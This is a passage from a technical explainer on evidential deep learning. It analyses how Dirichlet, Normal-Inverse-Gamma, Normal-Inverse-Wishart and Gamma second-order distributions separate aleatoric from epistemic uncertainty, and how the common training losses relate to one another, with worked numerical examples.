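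Averaging over a Normal-Inverse-Gamma gives a larger family of distributions, with the Gaussian as its limit as α goes to infinity. Jürgens and colleagues point out that the Dirichlet offers no such gain, because averaging over it returns ordinary class probabilities.

In the courier's case, a small α means that few trips have been observed. But a network trained on one target per input has no such count, and fits α to the shape of the errors. Heavy-tailed noise would then produce a small α even with a million examples, although more data would not remove that noise.

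Estimating the shape is also hard, because differences in shape appear mainly in the tails, where data are few. Meinert and Lavin show that near its centre a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom looks much like a rescaled one with 5. They also fitted samples drawn from known Student-t distributions, repeating the fit 200 times for each sample size. The estimates of both scale and degrees of freedom were biased for small samples, but less so as the samples grew.

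Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, trained networks on a cubic curve with purely Gaussian noise. The best α for such data is infinite, but their networks learned values near 2. The penalty on evidence worked against the likelihood, so the learned α partly reflects the penalty.

### The split that outcomes leave open

The Student-t density contains only three quantities: γ, α and c. The network has four outputs, and ν and β enter only through c = β(1 + ν)/ν. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, writes out the consequence. For any positive ν, setting

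β = c·ν / (1 + ν)

gives exactly the same distribution of outcomes. With α = 3 and c = 4, these are some of the choices:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

The uncertainty is half noise and half ignorance when ν = 1 and β = 2, but three quarters noise when ν = 3 and β = 3. All rows give the same predictive distribution over targets, so a dataset with one target per input can't distinguish between them, however large it is. Meinert and Lavin compare the problem to adding two independent Gaussian variables, where the total variance can be estimated from the sum but each variable's contribution can't.

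The Dirichlet has the same gap in S. The epistemic share of the total variance is 1/(S + 1) for the Dirichlet and 1/(ν + 1) for the Normal-Inverse-Gamma.

Papers outside machine learning describe the same gap. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), from particle physics, notes that a distribution with three effective parameters can't determine four network outputs. A review, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), warns that the learned epistemic part may not vanish even with infinite data. The algebra shows why, since more data improve the estimates of γ, α and c but not of ν.

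Repeated targets at the same input would distinguish the rows, because two targets that share μ and σ² have a correlation of 1/(ν + 1), which is ½ for ν = 1 and ¼ for ν = 3. As with repeated labels for a photograph, though, the correlation would not show how much the network has learned.

Another way out is to measure the noise separately. Wang shows that if an independent measurement gives the aleatoric variance u, and u is smaller than the total variance, then both missing parameters follow:

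β = (α − 1)·u

ν = u / (c/(α − 1) − u)

In the example, u = 1.5 gives β = 3 and ν = 1.5/0.5 = 3, which is the fourth row of the table. Wang applies this to simulated CT scans, where a computer can redraw the physical noise many times.

The formulas are correct, but they apply only if u measures the same thing as E[σ²]. Wang's u is the variance of the network's reconstructed image when the noise in the scan changes, while E[σ²] in the three-step model describes the scatter of the true image around its mean, given one scan. These can differ a lot. For example, a network that outputs the same image for every scan has a u of zero, however badly it predicts. I would therefore treat this application of the formulas as a first attempt.

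Without a measurement like this, ν depends on things like the training penalty, the network's starting weights or the path the optimiser takes.

### What four parameters cannot express

Even with the right ν, the family restricts the predictive distribution to be symmetric around γ, so a late courier and an equally early one get the same probability. The distribution also always assigns some probability to negative travel times.

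It also has a single peak, as does the second-order distribution behind it. Suppose half the plausible models predict a mean of 0 and half predict 10, all with a noise variance of 1. Then E[μ] = 5, Var(μ) = 25 and E[σ²] = 1, which requires γ = 5 and ν = 0.04. The fitted distribution is densest at a mean of 5, which none of the models predicts. *Trust It or Not* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in a system that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. Where a reflection or a repeated pattern allows several positions for a point, the model can mark the point as unreliable but can't list the alternatives.

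The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance is always 1/ν, which makes ν hard to read as an amount of data. For example, if a precise scale has a noise variance of 0.01 and an unfamiliar object's weight is uncertain with a variance of 1, then ν must be 0.01, or a hundredth of an observation. With a noisier scale whose variance is 1, ν becomes 1, although nobody has learned anything about the object. The conjugate prior ties uncertainty about the weight to the scale's noise, even though the two are physically unrelated.

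Meinert and colleagues suggest using 1/√ν, the ratio of the two standard deviations, as the epistemic measure and the width of the Student-t as the aleatoric one. This epistemic measure no longer depends on β, but it depends entirely on ν, which the likelihood doesn't determine.

The aleatoric and epistemic variances are both infinite when α is 1 or below. Amini and colleagues keep α above 1 by adding 1 to a positive output, but the variances still grow rapidly as α approaches 1. With c = 1, moving α from 1.1 to 1.01 raises the total variance from 10 to 100, but the distance from γ that contains half of all targets only grows from 0.76 to 0.81. Two networks with nearly the same predictions for typical cases can therefore give very different uncertainty estimates.

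Finally, the usual epistemic measure covers only the mean. Compare α = 3, β = 2 with α = 101, β = 100, both with ν = 1. Each gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1. But the standard deviation of σ² itself is β/((α − 1)·√(α − 2)), which is 1 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The first forecaster hardly knows how noisy the target is and the second knows it well, and Var(μ) is the same for both. (At α = 2 or below this standard deviation is infinite, and the networks of Meinert and colleagues ended up close to that boundary.)

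Jürgens and colleagues call it unnatural to leave out the second count, since the spread of the whole distribution depends on both. Of the seven methods in their overview that handle regression, five use the variance of the mean, one uses mutual information and one uses pseudo-counts. They also give the entropy of the whole distribution:

H = ½ + ln(√(2π)·β^(3/2)·Γ(α)) − ½·ln ν + α − (α + 3/2)·ψ(α)

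This does differ between the two forecasters, at 2.00 and 0.52, but it depends on the target's units. Expressing the target in millimetres instead of metres adds 3·ln 1000, or about 20.7, to each value.

Mutual information has no such problem. Subtracting the mean entropy of the plausible Gaussians from the entropy of the Student-t makes β cancel, and leaves

I = ½·ln(1 + 1/ν) + g(α)

where g(α) is roughly 1/(4α). The first term is the uncertainty about the mean and the second is the uncertainty about the noise. The two forecasters score 0.43 and 0.35, so mutual information registers the difference but gives it little weight. It inherits the main problem as well, because the first term can take any positive value without changing the fit to the data.

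### Several targets at once

Many problems have a target with several coordinates, such as a point in space. A model can output a separate Normal-Inverse-Gamma for each coordinate, but this can't express correlation between them. For example, an error in estimating an object's distance from a camera may make all three coordinates wrong together.

The Normal-Inverse-Wishart family handles this. It replaces the variance with a covariance matrix Σ, and the Inverse-Gamma with its matrix version, the Inverse-Wishart:

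Σ ~ Inverse-Wishart(Ψ, η)

μ given Σ ~ Normal(γ, Σ/ν)

Here Ψ is a matrix that sets the size and direction of the noise, and η is the number of virtual observations behind it. With one coordinate, Ψ = 2β and η = 2α. Meinert and Lavin derive the general formulas for d coordinates:

aleatoric: E[Σ] = Ψ / (η − d − 1)

epistemic: Cov(μ) = Ψ / (ν(η − d − 1))

The predictive distribution is a multivariate Student-t with η − d + 1 degrees of freedom and scale matrix Ψ(1 + ν)/(ν(η − d + 1)). The covariances are finite only if η exceeds d + 1, so predicting a point in three-dimensional space requires more than four virtual observations. The Normal-Wishart is the same family written in terms of the inverse of Σ, just as the Normal-Gamma is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma written in terms of the inverse variance.

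A full Normal-Inverse-Wishart over d coordinates has d(d + 3)/2 + 2 outputs, while d separate Normal-Inverse-Gammas have 4d. For three coordinates that is 11 outputs compared with 12, but for ten coordinates it is 67 compared with 40.

To test whether a network can learn the correlations, Meinert and Lavin placed 300 points around a circle and added noise along the radius. The horizontal and vertical errors are then perfectly correlated, and the sign of the correlation flips from one quadrant to the next. They trained 100 networks, using a version that ties ν to η. The networks recovered the correlation where points were plentiful, but the estimates became unstable near the sign flips and in the sparse part of the circle.

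Zhu and colleagues compared the two options on a much larger problem. They attached each kind of output to a pretrained model that predicts a 3D point for every pixel, and measured the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and actual error. On indoor scenes similar to the training data, the correlation was 0.488 with separate coordinates and 0.493 with the full matrix. On a less familiar dataset, the full matrix raised it from 0.323 to 0.348. These gains are small, and the model still treats pixels as independent even though neighbouring errors are often correlated.

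Even with the extra matrix, Ψ and ν enter the predictive distribution only through Ψ(1 + ν)/ν, so that distribution still does not determine how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance.

The Normal-Inverse-Wishart also forces the epistemic covariance to equal the aleatoric covariance divided by ν, so the two have the same shape and orientation. It therefore cannot represent a case where the noise is mainly along the line of sight but the epistemic uncertainty, because of gaps in the training data, is mainly sideways. Separate Normal-Inverse-Gammas can give each coordinate its own ν, but they cannot represent correlations between coordinates.

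## The Gamma family for counts and rates

Counts, such as the number of calls a repair service gets in a day, are whole numbers that can't fall below zero. The usual first-order prediction for a count is a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate θ:

p(y given θ) = θ^y · e^(−θ) / y!

Its mean and variance both equal θ, so θ is the only unknown. The conjugate family is the Gamma distribution, with density

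p(θ) = b^a/Γ(a) · θ^(a−1) · e^(−bθ)

It has mean a/b and variance a/b². An evidential network for counts outputs a and b at each input.

### Counting events and observations

Suppose n counts share the same θ and add up to s. Their joint likelihood is proportional to θ^s · e^(−nθ). Multiplying it by the Gamma density gives θ^(a+s−1) · e^(−(b+n)θ), which is another Gamma. The update, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives in the same way, is therefore

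a_new = a + s

b_new = b + n

So a is a running total of events and b of observations. Charpentier and colleagues therefore use b as the pseudo-count and a/b as the best guess of the rate. They start from a = b = 1, which is equivalent to one imagined day with one call.

If the repair service then gets 3, 1, 4 and 2 calls on four days, the updated distribution is Gamma(11, 5). Its mean is 2.2 calls a day, and 95% of its mass lies between 1.1 and 3.7. After 400 days and 1,000 calls, it would be Gamma(1001, 401), with a mean of 2.5 and 95% of its mass between 2.3 and 2.7.

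The Gamma has only one count of observations, b, so the mismatch between ν and 2α in the Normal-Inverse-Gamma can't arise. But b is still an awkward measure of knowledge, because the standard deviation of θ relative to its mean is 1/√a, which doesn't depend on b. Suppose a quiet line has Gamma(1, 10) and a busy one has Gamma(10000, 100). The quiet line has the smaller pseudo-count, and its mean rate of 0.1 calls a day has a relative standard deviation of 100%. The busy line's mean rate of 100 has a relative standard deviation of only 1%, but its variance is 1, a hundred times that of the quiet line. The quiet line is therefore more uncertain than the busy one when judged by pseudo-count, but less uncertain when judged by variance.

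### The negative binomial predictive distribution

To predict the next count, average the Poisson probability over the Gamma:

p(y) = b^a / (Γ(a)·y!) · ∫ θ^(a+y−1) · e^(−(b+1)θ) dθ

The integral has the Gamma form and equals Γ(a + y)/(b + 1)^(a+y), so

p(y) = Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a)·y!) · [b/(b + 1)]^a · [1/(b + 1)]^y

This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is a/b, and the law of total variance gives

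Var(y) = E[θ] + Var(θ) = a/b + a/b²

In the evidential reading, a/b is the aleatoric uncertainty and a/b² is the epistemic uncertainty. After the four days of calls, these are 2.2 and 0.44. The epistemic share of the total is 1/(b + 1), the same form as in the other two families.

The Gamma also works for waiting times. If events happen at rate θ, the time t until the next one has the exponential density θ·e^(−θt). The formulas in *Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems in the Exponential Family* (2025) show that each observed wait adds one to a and its length to b, so the two parameters swap the roles they have for counts. The predictive distribution is the Lomax, and the probability that a wait exceeds t is [b/(b + t)]^a. For a above 2, the epistemic share of the predictive variance is 1/a.

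### Parameters that single outcomes can determine

Dir(2, 2, 2) and Dir(20, 20, 20) give every label the same probability. The matching pair here, Gamma(4, 2) and Gamma(40, 20), both have a mean of 2 but give different predictions:

| Second-order distribution | Variance of the count | Chance of zero | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(4, 2) | 3.0 | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| Gamma(40, 20) | 2.1 | 14.2% | 1.9% |
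| θ known to be 2 | 2.0 | 13.5% | 1.7% |

With enough counts, one per input, a learner can tell these rows apart. The mean m and variance v of the counts are in fact enough to recover both parameters:

b = m / (v − m)

a = m² / (v − m)

Jürgens and colleagues prove that no two Gamma distributions lead to the same negative binomial. So a training penalty that changes b, unlike one that changes S or ν, always makes the fit to the counts worse.

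This appears to avoid the problem with the other two families. The spread no longer depends on the starting weights or on an arbitrary choice among equally good fits.

### Overdispersion looks like ignorance

The problem is that fitting a network gives b a different meaning from the one it has in the update rule. In the update rule, all n counts share one unknown θ, and the Gamma narrows as counts accumulate. When a network fits the negative binomial to one count per input, the likelihood treats each count as having its own θ, drawn separately from the Gamma. The fitted Gamma therefore describes how much the rate varies between cases with the same inputs.

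Suppose a network predicts the number of calls in a day from the day of the week alone, but the real rate also depends on the weather. On Mondays the rate has mean 2 and variance 1, so the counts have mean 2 and variance 3. These counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the rate follows a Gamma distribution, a fit to unlimited data converges to b = 2/(3 − 2) = 2 and a = 4. Even after training on millions of Mondays, the network's epistemic variance is then 1, as if it had seen only two.

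Now suppose the weather has no effect and Monday's calls are Poisson with mean 2. In the best fit, a and b grow without limit while a/b stays at 2, so the epistemic variance goes to zero regardless of how many Mondays are in the training set. The table compares the epistemic variance that the fit targets with the actual uncertainty in a mean estimated from n counts, which is the variance of the counts divided by n.

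| Training counts | Variance of the estimated mean | "Epistemic" variance of the ideal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, Poisson | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10,000, Poisson | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 10, overdispersed | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10,000, overdispersed | 0.0003 | 1 |

Real fits to ten counts scatter around these targets. In about two thirds of ten-day Poisson samples, the variance of the counts is no greater than their mean, and the best-fitting epistemic variance is exactly zero. The other samples give a positive value, but its size reflects chance variation in those ten counts.

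Whether the extra variance counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen inputs. With the day of the week as the only input, it is aleatoric, even though a weather report would explain it.

Forecasters also use the negative binomial when they aren't trying to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) trains a network on the negative binomial likelihood to output the distribution's two parameters. In the notation used here, the variance is m + m²/a = a/b + a/b², where m = a/b. In that paper, the second term describes variation in the earthquake counts. An evidential network trained on the same likelihood would learn the same value for this term, but it would be interpreted as the model's lack of knowledge.

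Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is arbitrary for counts too. But the data determine its value, so it is more exact to say that the estimate measures the wrong thing. Their simulations cover only classification and regression, so the argument for counts relies on the algebra, which is simple enough to support it.

Charpentier and colleagues tie b to their density estimate instead of fitting it freely to the counts. Their test on hourly bicycle rentals suggests that this leads to the opposite problem. They trained on summer data and modelled the rentals either as Poisson counts or as Gaussian real numbers. The typical errors were similar, at 51.8 and 49.9 rentals, but the calibration score, where lower is better, was 31.0 for the Poisson model and 1.95 for the Gaussian. An ensemble of Poisson networks scored even worse, at 55.3. They attribute the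 gap to a mismatch between the Poisson distribution and the task.

The size of the errors supports them. Poisson noise alone would produce a typical error of 52 only if the average hour had about 2,700 rentals, and the busiest hour in the dataset has fewer than 1,000. For an hour with 200 expected rentals, a negative binomial would need b of about 0.08 to produce errors that large. Read as a pseudo-count, that is less than a tenth of an observation, even in the middle of the training data. With only two parameters, the family can't accurately represent both the pseudo-count and the noise.

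The rental network's pseudo-count was still useful for ranking. When winter hours were the unfamiliar inputs, the Poisson version separated them from summer hours better than the Gaussian version did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 compared with 0.55.

### Counts that the family cannot fit

Since a/b² is never negative, the variance of a negative binomial is always at least its mean. Many counts vary less than that. If a photograph plainly shows twelve people, a good model should be nearly certain of the answer, but a Poisson or negative binomial prediction can put at most 11% on exactly twelve. (Waiting times have the same limit: a Lomax varies more than an exponential, so it can't describe a bus that comes every ten minutes.)

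An evidential network trained on such data would push b towards infinity to fit them as closely as it can. Its output would then show plenty of noise but no uncertainty about the rate, even after a handful of examples.

Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in ensembles in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*. On simulated counts, ensembles of Poisson and negative binomial networks overestimated the noise. Their epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement between the networks, was also high despite adequate training data. A poor noise model can therefore distort the epistemic estimate even when that estimate comes from a separate mechanism.

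An alternative is the Double Poisson distribution, whose second parameter can move the variance above or below the mean. For predicting the length of hospital stays, single networks with this output had an average error of 0.50 days, compared with 0.69 for the negative binomial and 0.60 for a Gaussian. The Gaussian beat the negative binomial even though it spreads probability over fractions of a day, so a flexible variance apparently mattered more than restricting the distribution to whole numbers.

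In a harsher test, Young and colleagues used networks that predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. They mixed reviews with verses from the King James Bible and used the total variance to pick out the verses. The AUROC was 0.28 for the negative binomial ensemble and 0.33 for the Poisson one, both worse than chance, and 0.85 for the Double Poisson. This is probably because a Poisson-type variance rises with the predicted mean, so a five-star review gets a higher variance than a verse scored at three. Ratings from one to five are not really counts, though, so this is an unusually bad case for the Poisson family.

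Excess zeros cause a different kind of misfit. Suppose the repair service is closed on half of all days, for reasons missing from the inputs, and the number of calls on the other days is Poisson with mean 4. The counts then have mean 2 and variance 6, and 51% of them are zero. Matching the mean and variance gives Gamma(1, 0.5), which predicts zero calls on only [0.5/1.5]^1 = 33% of days. It also predicts exactly one call on 22% of days, when the true figure is 4%.

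Matching the zeros instead requires b of about 0.18, which raises the variance to 13. A negative binomial can produce many zeros only if it also has a long tail of large counts, because a Gamma can't concentrate plausible rates both at zero and around 4. With either match, the network would output a pseudo-count below one and a large epistemic variance, however many days of data it was trained on.

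### The three families compared

Jürgens and colleagues cover the Dirichlet, Normal-Inverse-Gamma and Gamma families in one theorem. Like the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, the Gamma gives a predictive family larger than the first-order family, but of the three, only the Gamma's parameters can be determined from the predictive distribution.

| Family | Predictive distribution | Do single outcomes identify the parameters? | What the spread is confused with |
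|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | Class probabilities α_k/S | No, S is free | Effects of the penalty and starting weights |
| Normal-Inverse-Gamma | Student-t | No, ν is free once β adjusts to it | Effects of the penalty and starting weights; heavy-tailed noise, through α |
| Gamma | Negative binomial | Yes | Overdispersion, including excess zeros |

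## How networks are trained to output these parameters

An ordinary classifier can learn the right probabilities from labels alone. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way are labelled "cat". The usual training loss is the log loss, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the label. The average loss over these photographs is lowest when the network predicts "cat" with probability 0.7.

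Labels don't specify the distribution an evidential network should output. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) describes two kinds of data that would, either a target Dirichlet for each input or several lists of class probabilities drawn from that Dirichlet. Real datasets contain only outcomes, so each training method has to add its own target, penalty or density estimate.

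### Inner and outer losses

There are two ways to apply an ordinary loss to a second-order distribution, which Jürgens and colleagues call inner and outer. An inner loss averages the plausible predictions first and then scores the result. An outer loss scores each plausible prediction and then averages the scores. For a Dirichlet and a label y, the log loss becomes

inner: −ln E[p_y] = ln S − ln α_y

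outer: E[−ln p_y] = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

For the squared error, let y_k be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Then

inner: Σ (y_k − m_k)²

outer: Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1)

The extra sum is the Dirichlet's variance summed over the classes. The table gives all four losses for one photograph labelled class 1, under two outputs with the same means.

| Loss | Dir(6, 3, 1) | Dir(60, 30, 10) |
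|---|---|---|
| Log loss, inner | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Log loss, outer | 0.546 | 0.514 |
| Squared error, inner | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Squared error, outer | 0.309 | 0.265 |

The inner losses don't depend on S. The outer losses add a penalty for spread, so increasing S while holding the means fixed always lowers them. Neither kind has a term for how many similar photographs the network was trained on.

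For a Normal-Inverse-Gamma, the inner log loss is −ln of the Student-t density. The outer one is

½·[ln 2π + ln β − ψ(α) + (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν]

After four trips, the courier's parameters were γ = 12.4, ν = 5, α = 4 and β = 12.6. A fifth trip of 16 minutes gives an inner loss of 3.22 and an outer loss of 3.71. The outer loss includes a separate ν term that shrinks as ν grows. In the inner loss, ν appears only in combination with β.

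### Squared error with a penalty on wrong evidence

Sensoy and colleagues tried the inner log loss, the outer log loss and the outer squared error. They chose the squared error empirically, because the two log losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results, and left the theory behind the choice to later work.

They also prove that when every α_k is at least 1, the variance term for each class is smaller than its error term. A network can therefore gain more by correcting a bad prediction than by narrowing its Dirichlet.

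Training on the squared error alone still leaves some misleading evidence in place. For example, suppose a network learns that a large loop is evidence for the digit 0. An image of a 6 with a large loop also produces evidence for 0. If such sixes are rare, weakening the link would increase the total error on zeros more than it reduces the error on sixes.

Their remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) under P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The penalty takes three steps:

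1. Set the labelled class's parameter to 1 and leave the others alone.
2. Compute the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat one.
3. Multiply it by min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current pass through the training data, and add it to the loss.

With class 1 as the label, the first step turns Dir(6, 3, 1) into Dir(1, 3, 1), and the penalty at full weight is 0.63. With the same label, it turns Dir(41, 1, …, 1) into a flat Dirichlet, and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore does not increase with the amount of evidence the network produces for the labelled class.

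The penalty's weight increases gradually to give the network time to learn. If the penalty were strong from the start, the network might settle on a flat output for images that it misclassifies early on but could later classify correctly.

The penalty applies to legitimate evidence for a second class as well as to misleading evidence. If a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, evidence for 7 is penalized whenever the label is 1.

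### Hand-set targets and foreign inputs

Prior Networks use an explicit target Dirichlet for every training input. In their 2018 paper, Malinin and Gales used a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the labelled class for familiar images, and the flat Dirichlet for foreign ones. They set the total S of the sharp targets by hand, at 1,000 for handwritten digits and house numbers and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also left a little probability on the wrong classes in the mean of each sharp target, because a target exactly at the corner would be infinitely sharp and hard to fit.

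To get foreign images for a network trained on digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial ones from a statistical model with increased variance, so that they fell at the edge of the familiar range. For a network trained on house numbers, they took the foreign images from CIFAR-10, and for one trained on CIFAR-10, they took them from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Ulmer and colleagues describe later methods that train a generative network to produce the foreign inputs. Nobody can sample everything the network might meet in use, so in every case the designers decide which kinds of foreign input it learns to recognise.

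The 2019 paper simplified the target for a labelled image to 1 + T for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others, with T = 100. It also replaced the original "forward" KL divergence, KL(target‖output), with the "reverse" version, KL(output‖target).

The direction matters when the classes overlap. Suppose a certain kind of photograph is labeled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. Half the targets are then Dir(101, 1) and half are Dir(1, 101).

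Forward KL heavily penalizes an output that has little density where a target has a lot, so the best single output covers both corners and is about Dir(0.21, 0.21). Reverse KL penalizes an output that puts mass where a target has little, and the best output is Dir(51, 51), whose parameters are the average of the target parameters.

The total S is therefore 0.42 with forward KL and 102 with reverse KL. The flat target for foreign images has an S of 2, so with forward KL the ambiguous photograph would get less evidence than a foreign one. Malinin and Gales saw this pattern in a simulation with three overlapping classes, where mutual information after forward training was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. After reverse training, it was low inside the data and high outside.

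Training with reverse KL also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with forward KL, 7.5% with reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary network. On the house-number dataset, the error rates were 5.7%, 4.2% and 4.3%, respectively. The 2018 networks had avoided much of the drop in accuracy from forward KL by adding an ordinary log loss on these two datasets.

Malinin and Gales stress that forward KL is sensible when the correct target distributions, or samples from them, are available, as when a network learns to imitate an ensemble. The difficulty comes from constructing the targets from single labels.

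### Expected log loss with a pull towards the prior

*Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) starts from the conjugate update instead. Its method, Belief Matching, gives each image its own unknown class probabilities, with a Dirichlet prior over them. It updates that prior with the counts of the labels observed for that exact image, which almost always has only one label.

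With a single label, the prior has a large influence. If there are ten classes and each starts with a count of one, the labelled class ends with a mean probability of 2/11, or 18%. Starting each class at 0.01 gives a more useful 1.01/1.1, or 92%.

Small parameters are hard to train. The gradient of the loss involves ψ′, the derivative of the digamma function ψ, and ψ′(0.01) is above 10,000. Standard layers also keep a network's raw outputs near zero, and an exponential turns these into parameters near one.

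Joo and colleagues therefore keep the flat prior and weaken its pull. Their loss for one labelled image is

ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + λ·KL(Dir(α)‖Dir(1, …, 1))

The first part is the outer log loss. The best output for a single image is 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others. When λ = 1, the labelled class gets 2, and the output is the exact Bayesian update.

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, that gives Dir(101, 1, …, 1), with S = 110. Multiplying every parameter by λ gives Dir(1.01, 0.01, …, 0.01), the update from the weaker prior, with S = 1.1. The two distributions have the same mean, so Joo and colleagues can search over λ instead of the prior count.

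The multiplication matters a lot to anyone who reads S as an amount of data. Without it, one label adds 100 pseudo-counts. Shen and colleagues use λ = 0.0001 by default in their experiments, so one label adds 10,000.

The choice of λ can change which of the table's two Dirichlets has the lower loss. Their KL divergences from the flat Dirichlet are 1.24 for Dir(6, 3, 1) and 3.12 for Dir(60, 30, 10). With λ = 0.01, the full losses are 0.558 and 0.545, so the sharper Dir(60, 30, 10) has the lower loss. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.670 and 0.826, so the wider Dir(6, 3, 1) does.

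Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network use the same outer log loss but subtract λ times the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which rewards a wide output. (Ulmer and colleagues print the log-loss part with its sign reversed. Minimising that version would push evidence away from the right class.)

### One objective behind several recipes

Shen and colleagues show that most of these losses are the same. Take the hand-set target with 1 + T for the labelled class and 1 for the others. Its log density is

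ln Dir(p; target) = ln Dir(p; flat) + T·ln p_y + constant

Substituting this into the reverse KL divergence gives

KL(output‖target) = KL(output‖flat) + T·E[−ln p_y] + constant

Dividing the right-hand side by T and writing λ for 1/T gives the Belief Matching loss plus a constant. A reverse-KL Prior Network with T = 100 and no foreign images therefore has the same training objective as Belief Matching with λ = 0.01.

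The entropy version follows because the flat Dirichlet has constant density, so the KL divergence to it is the negative entropy plus a constant. Three methods with different justifications (a hand-set target, a Bayesian approximation and a general rule for updating beliefs) therefore reward the same outputs on the training data.

Their theorem also covers a version of Sensoy and colleagues' loss in which a Gaussian centred on p replaces the categorical likelihood p_y. The Gaussian's log density is proportional to minus the squared error. With this likelihood, the target is no longer a Dirichlet, but the argument has the same form.

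Shen and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the whole Dirichlet, without first removing the labelled class's evidence as the original 2018 loss does. For Dir(41, 1, …, 1) with class 1 as the label, their penalty before weighting is 13.4, while the original penalty is zero. The loss in the theorem therefore limits the evidence for the right class in a way that the 2018 loss does not, so conclusions drawn from the theorem don't automatically carry over to networks trained with the 2018 loss.

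In another test, Shen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. On simulated two-dimensional data, the uncertainty maps looked much the same as before. This suggests that the choice of target matters more than how the loss measures distance to it, although the comparison was visual.

The result extends to regression when the loss is an outer log loss with a KL penalty toward a prior, as in Natural Posterior Network. It doesn't cover the regression loss of Amini and colleagues, which is an inner loss with a different kind of penalty.

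### The Student-t loss and its penalty

Amini and colleagues train on the inner log loss of the Student-t distribution. They wanted to add a penalty like the one used in classification, but ran into two problems.

The natural counterpart of the flat Dirichlet is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma with no evidence, where ν and α are zero. The KL divergence to or from that distribution is undefined, because one direction involves Γ(0) and the other a division by zero. "Deep Evidential Regression" reports trying a small amount of evidence ε instead, but the results were extremely sensitive to ε. A real-valued target also has no wrong classes from which to remove evidence.

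They settled on a penalty that multiplies the size of the error by their measure of total evidence:

loss = −ln p(y) + λ·|y − γ|·(2ν + α)

For the courier's 16-minute trip, the error is 3.6 and the evidence is 2·5 + 4 = 14, so the penalty is 50.4 before weighting. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.50 to the inner loss of 3.22.

The penalty reduces evidence where the target is noisy, because errors are large there, so ν can be low even if the network has seen plenty of data. A reviewer objected that this detects conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence, and Amini and colleagues agreed. In a follow-up test, they measured the error in standard deviations and reported that the network then distinguished noise from a lack of evidence on simulated data with noise concentrated in the middle.

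The penalty also depends on the target's units. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies the penalty by 1,000 but only adds a constant to the log loss, so λ has to be divided by 1,000 to keep the same balance between the two. Amini and colleagues standardise the targets in their benchmark tests, which avoids the problem there.

The choice of λ strongly affects the epistemic uncertainty a network reports. When *Deep Evidential Regression* tested the method on a cubic curve, lowering λ made the uncertainty outside the training range fall towards zero, and raising λ inflated it. The paper found that 0.01 worked well for the curve and used 0.1 for estimating depth from photographs. How well a network fits the training targets can't show which λ is right, because that fit doesn't determine ν.

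Training can also stall, because the gradient that moves γ toward the target shrinks as ν falls. For the 16-minute trip, lowering ν from 5 to 0.05 with the other parameters unchanged cuts the gradient's size from 0.75 to 0.06. Training can therefore increase the uncertainty reported for a bad prediction and then do little to improve the prediction. Ulmer and colleagues describe a fix by Oh and Shin, who add a squared-error term that acts on γ directly and grows only linearly for large errors.

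### Pseudo-counts from a density

In the methods above, the network outputs the distribution's parameters directly. Shen and colleagues call this direct parameterisation and contrast it with density parameterisation. Charpentier and colleagues introduced density parameterisation because a direct output can take any value on inputs unlike the training data.

Posterior Network, from 2020, works in three steps. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of features z. For each class, a normalizing flow then estimates how densely the training examples of that class fill the space around z. (A flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple Gaussian through reversible steps, which makes the density easy to calculate.) Finally, the density becomes a count:

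α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z given class k)

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. Natural Posterior Network uses a single flow for all classes together. The flow gives the pseudo-count n = B·p(z), where B is a fixed "certainty budget", and a separate output gives the class probabilities χ_k. The result is α_k = 1 + n·χ_k.

A density has to integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere. Far from the training features it falls towards zero, and the output returns to the flat prior. This is an advantage over having the network output the parameters directly, but it holds only in feature space, and an encoder can still map an image unlike the training data to a region where the density is high.

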